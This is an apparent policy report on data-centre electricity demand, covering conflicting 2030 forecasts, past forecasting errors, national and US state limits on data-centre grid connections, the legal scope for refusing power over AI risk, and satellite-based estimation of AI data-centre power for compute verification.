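The Berkeley Lab and IEA forecasts conflict even though both count servers. The IEA expects US data centres to use 426 TWh in 2030, according to Mytton. If they used Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh instead, the IEA's world total of 950 TWh would leave about 300 TWh for all other countries, which already used about 255 TWh in 2025. Data-centre electricity use outside the US would then grow by less than 20% in five years, which is hard to reconcile with the data centres planned in Europe, Asia and the Middle East. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap between the forecasts to different assumptions about server shipments. Their choice to count all custom chips as American must also widen it.

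S&P Global's *multidimensional energy future* has a much higher scenario, in which data centres worldwide use 1,550 TWh in 2030. S&P Global expects growth of 12–16% a year, which would multiply demand by 1.8–2.1 between 2025 and 2030. That is about the same as the IEA's doubling, so most of the difference must come from the starting point. Working back from 1,550 TWh at those rates gives 740–880 TWh for 2025, compared with the IEA's 485 TWh.

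### Today's share of US electricity

Berkeley Lab estimates that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. It models growth of 22% in 2025, to about 234 TWh, or 5.6%. EPRI puts the current share at 4–5%. Other sources put it at 7%, and if that were right, data centres would already be more than halfway to Berkeley Lab's figure for 2030.

The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* (2026) credits the 7% to the IEA's yearly review of energy, but the figure isn't in the review's electricity chapter, *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. According to the chapter, US demand grew 2% in 2025 and data centres caused about half of that growth, which is a little over 40 TWh. Adding this to the 183 TWh that the IEA estimated for US data centres in 2024 gives about 225 TWh, or 5.4% of US demand.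 A 7% share would be 294 TWh, or about 60% of all the data-centre electricity that the IEA counts worldwide, up from a US share of 44% in 2024.

The Energy Institute, a professional body that publishes yearly energy statistics, is a clearer source for the 7%. *Data centers use more power in the US* (McCarthy, 2026) reports its figure for US data-centre use in 2025 as nearly 313 TWh. *Global energy demand continued to rise last year* (2026), from BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland, gives this as 7% of US generation and 40% of the world's data-centre use. That implies a world total of about 780 TWh, which is inside the range implied by S&P Global's forecast. Berkeley Lab excludes cryptocurrency mining, and if the Energy Institute includes it, that could explain part of the gap between their figures. A 2030 forecast from one of these two sources is not directly comparable with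 a 2025 figure from the other.

### Growth of AI demand alone

Ostrovsky writes that US AI data centres could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if the recent trend continues, and describes that trend as demand roughly doubling every year. Five years of doubling would end at 100 GW only if US AI demand started at about 3 GW. From the 5 GW that EPRI estimated for 2025, reaching 100 GW in five years would take growth of 1.8-fold a year. From 15 GW at the end of 2025, the round figure used earlier to test growth against the grid, it would take about 1.5-fold a year (100 ÷ 15 = 6.7, and 1.46⁵ ≈ 6.7), and annual doubling would pass 100 GW in the autumn of 2028.

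The comparison also depends on whether the 100 GW is capacity or average use. An average of 100 GW would be 876 TWh a year, more than Berkeley Lab's highest figure for all US data centres. If the 100 GW is capacity and about half is in use on average, the total would be 438 TWh, close to Berkeley Lab's central case, in which AI servers and their cooling use about 400 TWh.

The IEA expects growth in electricity use at AI-focused sites to slow much more, from 50% in 2025 to an average of 25% a year, which would triple their use by 2030. Its satellite tracking gives some reason to think this forecast is too low. According to Asianet Newsable, the agency follows 93 purpose-built AI sites whose capacity grew tenfold in two years, to 17 GW in September 2026, and should reach about 50 GW when complete. Running at 60–80% of capacity, 50 GW would use 263–350 TWh a year. The IEA's November outlook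 has AI sites adding about 390 TWh by 2030, so these 93 could account for 70–90% of the increase, and developers are building others. The outlook would then be too low unless many of the sites open late. The IEA does expect delays, and attributes its moderate forecast to shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment.

### Forecasts that were too high

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* describes the costliest American forecasting error. Electricity demand in the Pacific Northwest had grown 7% a year for 20 years, and around 1970 forecasters assumed this would continue. The Washington Public Power System began building five nuclear reactors to meet the expected shortfall. The energy shocks of the mid-1970s slowed demand growth, and the utility finished only one. In July 1983 it announced that it could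 not repay $2.25 billion in bonds, the largest public bond failure in US history. Some customers in the region are still paying for the unfinished reactors.

A modest error in the forecast growth rate can cause trouble on that scale. Demand growing at 7% a year nearly doubles in a decade, while at 3% a year it rises by a third. A utility that plans for 7% and gets 3% will, after a decade, have built for almost 50% more demand than it has.

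American utilities kept overestimating demand. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Das, Koomey and Schmidt, 2025) compared forecasts with actual generation from 2009 to 2023 for 14 utilities and grid operators, which together produce about three quarters of US electricity. Generation rose slowly, and the forecasts usually exceeded it. The chipmaker Nvidia paid for the study, and Koomey also receives funding from Amazon and Microsoft, but the comparison uses the utilities' federal filings.

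In 1999 the energy analyst Mark Mills estimated that the internet used 8% of US electricity. In a Forbes article with Peter Huber, he predicted that the digital economy would use half the grid's output within a decade. Koomey, then at Berkeley Lab, and his colleagues counted the equipment and estimated that all office and network devices used about 2%, or 3% including telecommunications and electronics manufacturing. Mills's forecast was wrong, and so was his estimate of current use, because nobody had yet measured how much electricity the equipment used.

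The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had much better data when it reported to Congress in 2007. It estimated that servers and data centres had used 61 TWh in 2006 and could use more than 100 TWh by 2011 if trends continued. Data-centre electricity use had about doubled between 2000 and 2005, according to Das and colleagues. But growth then slowed, and Berkeley Lab later estimated the 2014 total at only 70 TWh.

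### The flat decade and its end

Eric Masanet, Koomey and others explained the slowdown in the journal Science in 2020. They estimated that computing in the world's data centres rose about 550% between 2010 and 2018, while electricity use rose 6%. Computing grew about 26% a year, but the energy needed per unit of computing fell about 20% a year, which almost cancelled the growth. Companies were moving work from half-idle servers in their own offices to large cloud data centres, which kept fewer servers busier and wasted less power on cooling.

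People who doubt today's forecasts often point to the 2010s, and Das and colleagues argue that new efficiency gains could again offset some of the growth. But in the 2010s, efficiency gains only had to keep up with growth of 26% a year. Sales of AI computing capacity have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and a 40% yearly improvement in chip efficiency offsets only a small part of that.

Cloud companies have also used up much of the earlier gain. Mytton points out that AI developers already put their chips in efficient buildings. Smith and colleagues estimate that the average PUE at US data centres serving AI was 1.145 in 2024, so removing all cooling and electrical losses there would save less than 13% of their power. Better software could still save a lot. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but users have moved to agents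 and video generation, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text.

In 2016, Berkeley Lab forecast that US data centres would use about 73 TWh in 2020, barely more than in 2014. This was close to EPRI's estimate for 2020 of about 2% of US electricity, or somewhat under 80 TWh. But extending the flat trend to 2023 would have given less than half the actual total of around 170 TWh. The number of AI servers grew from almost none in 2018 to 4.2 million by 2024.

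### Forecasts that were too low

Most forecasters have raised their forecasts since 2023. EPRI's new range for 2030 is 60% higher than its previous one, according to Wilson and colleagues. Between December 2025 and July 2026, BloombergNEF raised its 2030 forecast by 52% and its 2035 forecast by 83%.

An increase in a forecast for 2030 does not show that the older figure was wrong, since the outcome is not yet known. Comparing forecasts with outcomes gives better evidence, but few such comparisons are available. BloombergNEF forecast about 40 GW of installed US capacity for the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 47 GW, 16% more. Texas had the largest miss, with 8.9 GW against a forecast of 7.4 GW, Utility Dive reports.

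Utilities' forecasts have also started to come true. In 2023 the group that Das and colleagues studied raised its forecast sharply, to growth of about 2.4% a year for a decade. US demand then grew by 2.8% in 2024 and 2% in 2025, according to the IEA, an average of 2.4%. Two years is a short test, and a cold winter raised demand in 2025. Still, assuming that utilities always forecast too much would have been wrong in both years.

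Forecasters who count servers have not raised their figures as much as those who count projects. Berkeley Lab's new estimate for 2024 is at the low end of the range it published that year, mainly because shipment data now show fewer AI chips sold in 2023 and 2024. Its central figure for 2028, 464 TWh, is in the middle of its earlier range of 325–580 TWh. The IEA has changed its 2030 total by only 6% in about a year and a half, and growth of 17% in 2025 matched its projections. Developers may have been listing projects faster than they could build them, which would explain the larger increases in forecasts that count projects, although BloombergNEF's undercount for 2025 shows that some of the increase reflects real construction.

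### Duplicate requests

A developer usually wants one site but does not know which utility can supply it soonest, so it asks several at once for prices and connection dates and later drops the slower or more expensive ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls this "queue shopping". Each utility may include the project in its own demand forecast.

If a developer wants a 1 GW connection and applies to three utilities, their queues contain 3 GW for one data centre. The developer may also need less than 1 GW, because data centres fill with servers gradually and developers often request oversized connections. If the finished site uses half of its connection on average, its average demand is 0.5 GW, a sixth of the 3 GW requested. No single utility can identify the duplicate applications, because there is no public national list of projects to check them against.

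Requests from large users to connect to the Texas grid, about three quarters of them from data centres, rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to 130 GW in April 2025 and more than 230 GW in January 2026, according to the IEA. The grid's record demand is about 85 GW. Nobody knows how many of these requests are duplicates, but a similar queue in Ohio gives some indication. AEP Ohio's queue fell from 30 GW to 13 GW after the utility imposed stricter requirements on data-centre applicants in 2025.

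The 17 GW that left may not all have been duplicates. Some applicants may have had real plans but too little money to meet the new terms, and others may have gone to a state with easier terms. Even so, a planner who counts every request in a queue as future demand could easily overestimate demand by a factor of two or more. Many utilities now assign each project a probability of being built based on its stage of development, which removes much of the error if the probabilities are right.

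Inflated forecasts can cost other customers money before anyone builds a data centre. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and midwestern states rose 76% in the year to early 2026, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to the data-centre build-out. Ostrovsky reports that some observers blame the grid operator's flawed forecasts more than actual load. Texas relies less on forecasts to set prices, and its prices rose much less despite its data-centre boom.

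### How wrong the 2030 figures could be

The EPA and planners in the Pacific Northwest projected continued growth shortly before it slowed, and Berkeley Lab in 2016 projected flat demand shortly before it rose. Each forecast extended a recent trend that then changed because of something outside the model, either energy prices, the move to cloud computing or the arrival of AI. Forecasts made in 2026 assume that fast growth will continue, so a similar change would most likely make them too high. One possible cause, according to the IEA, is a loss of confidence among lenders and shareholders. Growth depends on their funding because the IEA estimates that data centres will need $3.9 trillion of investment from 2026 to 2030, more than AI companies can pay for from their own funds.

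The published ranges are probably too narrow. Berkeley Lab's range of 521–843 TWh comes from setting every uncertain assumption to its lowest or its highest value at once, but it leaves out new technology, regulation, and shortages of chips or electricity. Smith and colleagues do not attach a probability to it. Past errors have been larger. The EPA's forecast for 2011 was more than 40% above what data centres used even in 2014, and BloombergNEF's central forecast for 2030 changed by 52% in seven months.

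If Berkeley Lab's 2030 forecast of 649 TWh is off by up to a factor of 1.5 in either direction, US data centres will use between about 430 and 970 TWh that year. The low figure nearly matches the IEA's forecast and would require data centres to add about 40 TWh a year, as they did in 2025. The high figure would require them to add nearly 150 TWh a year, about 50% more than the whole country has ever sustained. Supply limits therefore make the upper end much less likely than the lower one, unless developers can build their own power plants far faster than they have so far.

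## Places that already limit data centres by power or grid capacity

Governments can also hold data-centre growth below what the power supply would allow, and several have tried. Most wanted to keep the electricity supply reliable. American regulators also want to stop households from paying for grid equipment that only data centres need. Very few lawmakers have tried to limit data centres in order to slow AI, and only one measure described here, an American bill, has that aim.

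How a developer can satisfy a rule depends on the rule's aim. A company can usually meet a reliability rule by bringing its own power plant, or meet a rule about bills by paying more. A rule meant to slow AI would have to hold even for a developer with plenty of electricity and money.

### Ireland

Data centres used 5% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 14% in 2021, with most of the growth around Dublin. In November 2021 Ireland's Commission for Regulation of Utilities declined to impose an explicit moratorium but set conditions for new connections. The broadcaster RTÉ reported that the grid operator, EirGrid, then confirmed it would not connect new data centres in Dublin for the foreseeable future. EirGrid would consider applications elsewhere case by case. The refusal was based on location, with no megawatt threshold. The stated reason was reliability, and EirGrid had issued seven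 warnings of tight supply in a recent 12-month period.

Data centres kept using more electricity despite the restriction. Their metered use rose from 4,012 GWh in 2021 to 7,663 GWh in 2025, according to the Central Statistics Office. The 2025 figure was 23% of the national total and equals an average draw of about 875 MW. Growth averaged 18% a year, compared with 20% a year from 2015 to 2020. Everyone else's use rose by only 3% in total over the four years, so data centres accounted for about four fifths of the country's growth while the restriction was in force.

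Irish data centres' electricity use kept growing mainly because EirGrid had already promised a lot of capacity. RTÉ reported that projects in the pipeline would go ahead, and KPMG's *Ireland's data centre policy reset* forecasts that sites with existing connection agreements will supply much of the growth in the coming decade. Data centres fill up with servers over several years, so a halt to new agreements takes years to affect electricity use. The halt may now be slowing growth, which was 31% in 2022, 20% in 2023 and 10% in both 2024 and 2025. Data centres worldwide used 17% more electricity in 2025.

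Some data-centre developers in Ireland turned from the power grid to the gas grid. The Irish Times' *15 data centres awaiting decision on gas network connection* (2025) reports that 11 data centres had contracts for gas, with a combined maximum load of 2,100 MW, and that another 15 applicants would bring the total to about 7,400 MW. These figures measure fuel, of which a generator turns perhaps half into electricity. The head of the data-centre company Equinix said that sites often want gas only for backup. Even so, the applications show how a limit on one network moves demand to another. Data Center Dynamics' *EirGrid warns Irish government mass exodus of data centers possible* reports that the grid operator, EirGrid, also worried that developers without a connection would leave the country.

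The CRU replaced the restriction in December 2025. Under the new policy, which EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy* (2026) puts into practice, a data centre's obligations depend on the most power it may draw from the grid. The thresholds are in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which for a data centre are nearly the same as megawatts:

- Below 1 MVA, the policy does not apply, though EirGrid still considers the location.
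- From 1 to 10 MVA, the site needs its own generating unit, large enough to cover its full connection.
- At 10 MVA and above, the developer must provide new generation or storage on site or on the same local network, with a separate connection and meter, and sell its output into the electricity market.

EirGrid counts each plant at less than its full capacity to allow for breakdowns, so a 30 MVA data centre needs about 34.8 MW of generators before any credit for renewables. The data centre cannot switch on until the plant is ready. For the first six years the plant can burn gas. After that, new Irish renewable projects must produce at least 80% as much electricity each year as the data centre uses, or EirGrid may reduce the connection's capacity or end the contract. EirGrid will not process applications in areas where the network is full.

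This policy is more a condition of entry than a cap. The law firm Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) notes that data centres meeting the generation rule are exempt from compulsory cuts in emergencies. A survey by the grid companies suggested that developers might add 5.8 GW under the policy, close to Ireland's record demand of 6.02 GW. *Potential impact of the Large Energy User Connection Policy* (Bonserio and Daly, 2026) calculates that data centres would use 55% of Ireland's electricity if developers built all of it by 2040 and ran it at 80% of capacity. This is an upper bound, because developers rarely build everything they mention in a survey, but the policy would not stop them from doing so.

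### Singapore and Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when they used 7% of its electricity, according to Fortune (2025). It imports power and has little land, and both were under strain. It has since allocated new capacity by competition. The Straits Times' *Four operators approved to expand data centres; 200MW of new capacity allocated* describes two rounds. The first opened in 2022, and four winners shared 80 MW a year later. In the second, Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia each won 50 MW in August 2026.

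The total is 280 MW in seven years, about a quarter of what Amazon's New Carlisle site draws for computing. More than 20 proposals competed in the second round. According to the Economic Development Board's fact sheet *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected* (2026), the winners must get at least half their power from low-carbon sources and use liquid cooling. The agencies also favoured proposals that would bring advanced AI computing to Singapore, so the government is both rationing data-centre power and using the allocations to attract AI.

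Much of the demand that Singapore turned away went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. In February 2024, the market-research firm DC Byte (2024) counted more than 1,500 MW of capacity there, including sites still in planning, most of it from the previous three years. Gulf Times' *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026) puts the investment in Johor after the moratorium at $35 billion. Fitch Ratings expects the applicants who lost in 2026 to follow, according to Business Today's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026).

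The Malaysian state of Johor rejected up to 30% of new data-centre applications in 2025, partly because power lines and substations would not be ready in time, according to The Business Times' *Johor data centres hit ‘time to power’ bottleneck*. Malaysian data centres drew 850 MW that year of the 1,550 MW approved, and the government concluded that developers were hoarding capacity. The Business Times' *Malaysia data centre boom enters ‘reset mode’ as resource, funding realities bite* reports that, in response, operators that use less than 85% of the power they declared must pay RM8.50 (about $2) a month for each kilowatt of shortfall. A kilowatt runs roughly one H100, which rents for about $1,750 a month, so the penalty matters far less to a company with chips to install than to a speculator with an empty site.

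Malaysia also screens data-centre applicants by intended use. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in early 2026 that the government had spent about two years turning away data centres unrelated to AI, according to CNA's *Malaysia’s curb on non-AI data centres seen as ‘strategic throttle’*. This restriction benefits AI developers because it keeps scarce power for them.

### The Netherlands, Denmark and China

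The Dutch government halted the largest new data centres in February 2022 to protect scarce land and renewable power. The halt covered sites of more than 10 hectares that use at least 70 MW, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Dutch government halts hyperscale data centers pending new rules*. It exempted parts of two coastal municipalities, Het Hogeland and Hollands Kroon, which have space, wind power and existing sites, according to the law firm CMS's *Netherlands prohibits creating hyperscale data centres until national guidelines are passed*.

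Construction continued in the Netherlands after the 2022 rule, partly under permits that predated it. Techzine's *Seven new hyperscale data centers to be built in the Netherlands* lists seven such sites under construction, of up to 10 hectares and up to 70 MW each. Those maximums match the legal limit, and developers may well have planned the sites to fit it. Data centres used 5,100 GWh in 2024, or 4.6% of the country's electricity, and Statistics Netherlands' *Data centres consume 4.6 percent of the Netherlands’ electricity* reports that their use is still rising, though a little more slowly than before. Grid congestion may now limit Dutch data centres more than the 2022 rule does, since in many places the grid has no capacity for new large customers.

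Denmark's grid operator, Energinet, paused new connection agreements in March 2026 after receiving requests for capacity totalling many times the country's peak demand. The pause covered all kinds of customers and is too recent to show up in annual consumption figures.

China regulates the efficiency of data centres more than their size. A 2024 national plan set a target for average PUE below 1.5 by the end of 2025, with limits of 1.25 for large new sites and 1.2 for projects in the national computing hubs. Officials also review the energy use of big projects before construction, and provinces have had energy quotas to meet. These rules have helped to push data centres from crowded eastern cities towards inland provinces with spare power, but they do little to limit computation. A 150 MW site has 100 MW for its servers at a PUE of 1.5 and 120 MW at 1.25, so a site that meets the stricter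 standard can run 20% more chips on the same grid connection.

### Large-load rules in the United States

American utilities and grid operators increasingly put very big customers in a separate class called large loads. The threshold varies widely, so a 60 MW site may count as a large load in one state but not in another. *Governing the Energy Bottleneck*, a 2026 law review article by Wiseman and McHale, cites a database in which the median threshold for a special large-load rate was 25 MW and the highest was 500 MW. The central plains grid operator proposed 10 MW for customers on low-voltage lines and 50 MW for those on high-voltage lines.

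Texas passed the best-known reliability law, Senate Bill 6, in June 2025. It covers electricity users that draw 75 MW or more. Those that connect after 2025 must install equipment that lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency. Applicants must also pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere in Texas, which should discourage duplicates. Requests kept arriving in large numbers, though the state utility commission was still writing the detailed rules in January 2026.

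The grid operator PJM proposed a similar bargain in January 2026. If a new large load did not bring its own generation, PJM could reduce that load's supply before other customers' when power ran short.

The dispute in PJM's territory is mostly about money. Wiseman and McHale cite the region's independent market monitor, who calculated that existing and expected data centres had raised the cost of PJM's 2026–27 capacity auction by $7.3 billion, or 82%. Utilities pass that cost on to their customers. A study for Virginia's legislature found that current rates charged data centres fairly, but that growth in demand could still add $14 to $37 to a typical household's monthly bill by 2040.

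In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies signed a pledge at the White House to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades that their data centres require. The pledge is voluntary and does not limit how much they build.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity and long-distance transmission, has had trouble fitting large electricity users such as data centres into its rules. In 2024 it refused to let Amazon take more power directly from a nuclear plant next to its data centre in Pennsylvania. It also rejected a special wholesale rate that Basin Electric, a power cooperative in the northern plains, designed for large users such as cryptocurrency mines. Wiseman and McHale point out that rejecting this rate may have shifted costs to other customers or encouraged utilities to find other ways of turning large users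 away. In December 2025 FERC found that the grid operator PJM's rules for data centres beside power plants were unreasonable because they lacked clear terms, and ordered PJM to write new ones.

### Moratoria and the Sanders bill

Some American politicians want to stop data-centre construction outright. Maine came closest to a statewide ban in April 2026, when its legislature passed a moratorium of about a year and a half on data centres of 20 MW or more. Governor Janet Mills's veto kept the bill from becoming law. Towns and counties have had more success because they control zoning and can refuse a building even without any say over electricity.

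Supreme Court precedent makes it harder for developers to challenge such a pause as a taking of their property. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a temporary building moratorium, which lasted 32 months in that case, does not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. A developer can still argue that a particular pause is unreasonable, or that a town exceeded its powers under state law.

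Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centres in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June (Ocasio-Cortez's office, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The sponsors openly say they aim to slow AI. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, describes "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity".

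The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed one or more laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended the pause. One condition is that the federal government review and approve AI products before release, to ensure among other things that they do not threaten "the future of humanity". The others concern jobs, shared wealth, household bills, climate, local consent, subsidies and union labour. Even if strict testing rules for AI models became law, the moratorium would therefore continue until Congress had also met the other conditions, such as dealing with job losses from AI.

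The bill's definition covers two kinds of site, and the 20 MW threshold that press accounts often cite applies to only one of them. The first is a site of any size that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. The second is a site above 20 MW that can deliver 20 kilowatts or more to a single rack of servers or uses liquid cooling. The second kind need not run AI, so a bank's data centre could fall under the ban.

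The bill regulates construction, so a developer could not avoid it by building a gas plant on site, which is possible under the Irish policy. Existing data centres could keep operating and training new models. Whether they could replace old chips with better ones would depend on how a court interpreted "upgrading", which the bill also leaves undefined.

The bill would also forbid exports of chips and computers for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. No other measure in this section is meant to stop computing from moving abroad. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

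### Separating the effect of a rule from everything else

| Place and year | Threshold | Main aim | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2019 | none; government allots capacity | save energy and land | 280 MW allotted by 2026; growth in Johor |
| Ireland, 2021 | none; depends on location | reliability | use up 91% from 2021 to 2025; interest in gas |
| Netherlands, 2022 | 10 hectares and 70 MW | save land and renewable power | seven large sites under construction |
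| Texas, 2025 | 75 MW | reliability | connection requests kept rising |
| Ireland, 2025 | 1 and 10 MVA | reliability, with renewables | possible 5.8 GW of new demand |
| Maine, 2026 | 20 MW | pause all large sites | governor's veto |
| Sanders bill, 2026 | 20 MW, or any size if used for AI at scale | slow AI, among others | no vote expected |

The evidence in the table is too weak to show that these limits don't work. Nobody knows how much electricity Irish data centres would have used without the restriction. Their use might have grown by 25% a year instead of 18%. Governments also tend to impose limits where demand is growing unusually fast, so a restricted place can outgrow its neighbours even if the restriction holds back a lot of construction. A proper test would need a similar country that set no limit, but Ireland has no close match because of its concentration of American technology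 companies.

Displacement is just as hard to measure. Johor had cheaper land and power than Singapore before 2019, and the AI boom that began in late 2022 would have brought it data centres in any case. Most of the capacity DC Byte counted appeared in the three years to early 2024, which overlap with both the moratorium and the boom. Much of the evidence also comes from credit analysts and market researchers reporting what developers tell them, which is good evidence that some projects moved but doesn't reliably show how many.

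Global totals can't show the effect of local limits either, because the places with limits are small. Irish data centres drew an average of about 875 MW in 2025, about 1.6% of the worldwide total for data centres. If Ireland had halved that load and none of the displaced servers had moved elsewhere, the global figures would barely have changed. No large group of countries has adopted limits together, so there is no evidence of what developers would do if they had nowhere else to build. Johor's rejections are weak evidence that neighbouring places also reach their limits.

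### Refusing power because of what a model might do

A regulator that denied a company a grid connection to stop it from training a model the regulator believed was dangerous would probably be acting unlawfully under the usual American standard, which requires electricity service to be "just, reasonable, and not unduly discriminatory". The states apply this standard to retail rates and local infrastructure, while FERC applies it to wholesale power and transmission. Wiseman and McHale's article focuses on what the standard requires when a single customer wants as much power as a city.

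The word "unduly" allows utilities to treat customers differently, as long as the difference relates to the service. A utility can ask a data centre for a larger deposit if it needs a new substation, or cut it off first in an emergency if its load endangers the grid. But two data centres with the same load impose the same costs on the grid, even if one runs weather forecasts and the other trains a model that could help someone build a weapon. A regulator that refused only the second would need the authority to consider more than cost and reliability.

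Regulators might look for that authority in the phrase "public interest", which appears in many utility statutes. The US Supreme Court read the phrase narrowly in *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976). Civil rights groups had asked the commission, FERC's predecessor, to forbid employment discrimination at the companies it regulated. The Court held that "public interest" in the federal power and gas statutes refers to plentiful supply at reasonable prices and gives no general mandate to promote public welfare. The commission could consider discrimination only where it affected matters such as the companies' costs. By the same reasoning, FERC could act on an AI model that threatened the grid, but would have little basis to act on one that threatened anything else. Some state statutes give commissions wider duties, so a state regulator might have a better case.

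Federal commissioners have cited AI as a reason to connect data centres. FERC's chairman, Willie Phillips, dissented when the commission turned down Amazon's request in 2024 because he thought the refusal put the US lead in AI at risk.

According to the law firm Arthur Cox, EU law sets out specific grounds for refusing a grid connection, and Irish grid operators must give objective and justified reasons for a refusal. The Dutch government told the lower house of parliament in a written answer that grid operators allocate capacity without discrimination and without considering what the customer will use it for.

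Three environmental groups have sued the CRU, Ireland's utilities regulator, in Dublin over its new data-centre policy, which they argue will lock in fossil fuels and breach Irish climate law. According to the Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026), the CRU says its main job is to keep supply secure and it has no power to impose express emissions requirements on data centres. The judge reserved his decision in November 2026. If the CRU is right, it would be odd for a similar body to have power over the behaviour of an AI model, which has far less to do with electricity than carbon emissions do.

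Legislatures and governments have more freedom. The governments of Singapore and Malaysia decide who may build data centres, so they can already choose among them by purpose, and they do. They could also ask applicants to submit their models for safety testing, although both countries now use their discretion to attract AI. In the United States, Congress or a state legislature could write such a condition into law, as the Sanders bill would.

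On 14 January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which told the defence and energy departments to find federal sites to lease for very large AI data centres. Developers seeking a site had to supply enough new clean power to match their needs, accept security requirements, and help the government evaluate the national-security risks of models developed there. These duties were conditions of the lease, so no utility had to judge an AI model.

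The order applied only to companies that wanted to build on federal land, so a developer who disliked the terms could build on private land instead. President Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025 with an order meant to speed up permits for data centres needing more than 100 MW. The next day the Department of Energy named four of its own sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge and Paducah.

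## Power use as a way to find and check AI data centres

A government can learn something from who uses electricity, even if it never refuses anyone supply. Enforcing a rule on AI computing, such as a national licence or a treaty between rivals, requires knowing where the computing happens, and large data centres are much easier to find than the chips inside them.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are small enough to ship as ordinary freight. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten, even after years of export controls. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI that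 surpasses humans at every mental task.

Running those chips would take between 174 MW and 1.7 GW, at 1,740 watts each including cooling. A site of that size needs a substation, cooling plant and usually an air-quality permit for its generators. The substation and cooling plant take a long time to build and are hard to move. At the large sites tracked in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, which gives an observer plenty of time to notice.

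The comparison slightly understates the value of chip tracking, because the two methods provide different information. A smuggled chip draws the same power as a legal one, so electricity data can help locate computing but can't show whether the owner obtained the chips lawfully.

### From satellite image to estimate

Epoch AI finds most sites through company announcements, news, social media and existing databases. Finding one site often leads to another. While looking for Meta's Prometheus in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, its researchers also found Amazon and Microsoft data centres. When they read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land, then recognised the buildings because they matched Amazon's in Indiana.

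A warehouse can look much like a data centre from above, so Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and a substation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent enough to show when builders clear the land and put on roofs, but counting the fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less.

The fans matter because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling plant has to match the computing load. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and width of its fans. The site's IT power then follows:

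IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Multiplying IT power by the peak PUE gives facility power. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the building listed a water flow that converts to about 212 MW.

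The method fails if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 GW for a building at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which was implausibly high for the building's size. It had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which remove far more heat for the same fan area.

If a company has disclosed how many chips it installed, Epoch AI can calculate IT power from that number instead. It trusts this method more, but companies rarely disclose the number. Air permits also help because they list the backup generators, and many owners buy enough to cover the site's peak load. Six sources on OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

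To convert power to compute, Epoch AI usually assumes that a site holds the chips its owner was buying about three months before it opened, such as Nvidia B200s at a Microsoft site that opened in spring 2025. A wrong guess can throw the estimate off by about a factor of two, because a building with 100 MW of IT power could run about 69,000 H100s or enough Google TPU v7 chips to match about 140,000 H100s. Satellite images therefore give a better estimate of a site's power than of its computing capacity.

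### Accuracy and coverage

The cooling model could in principle be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because the same cooling unit can run at different settings, but its estimates have been closer than that so far. At the two sites where Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. At sites where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same data, so it will probably be less accurate at new sites.

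Epoch AI's overall margin is more cautious, at a factor of 1.4 for about 80% of its estimates of IT power. An inspector could use such estimates to catch a large false declaration, but would need a meter to settle a small discrepancy.

Forecasts for unfinished sites are less reliable. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Amazon's New Carlisle site to reach 1 GW of facility power in January 2026, and it had about 1.1 GW by March. Epoch AI also expected Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, to nearly reach 1 GW in March, but in late November still listed it at 636 MW of IT power, or about 760 MW with cooling and losses.

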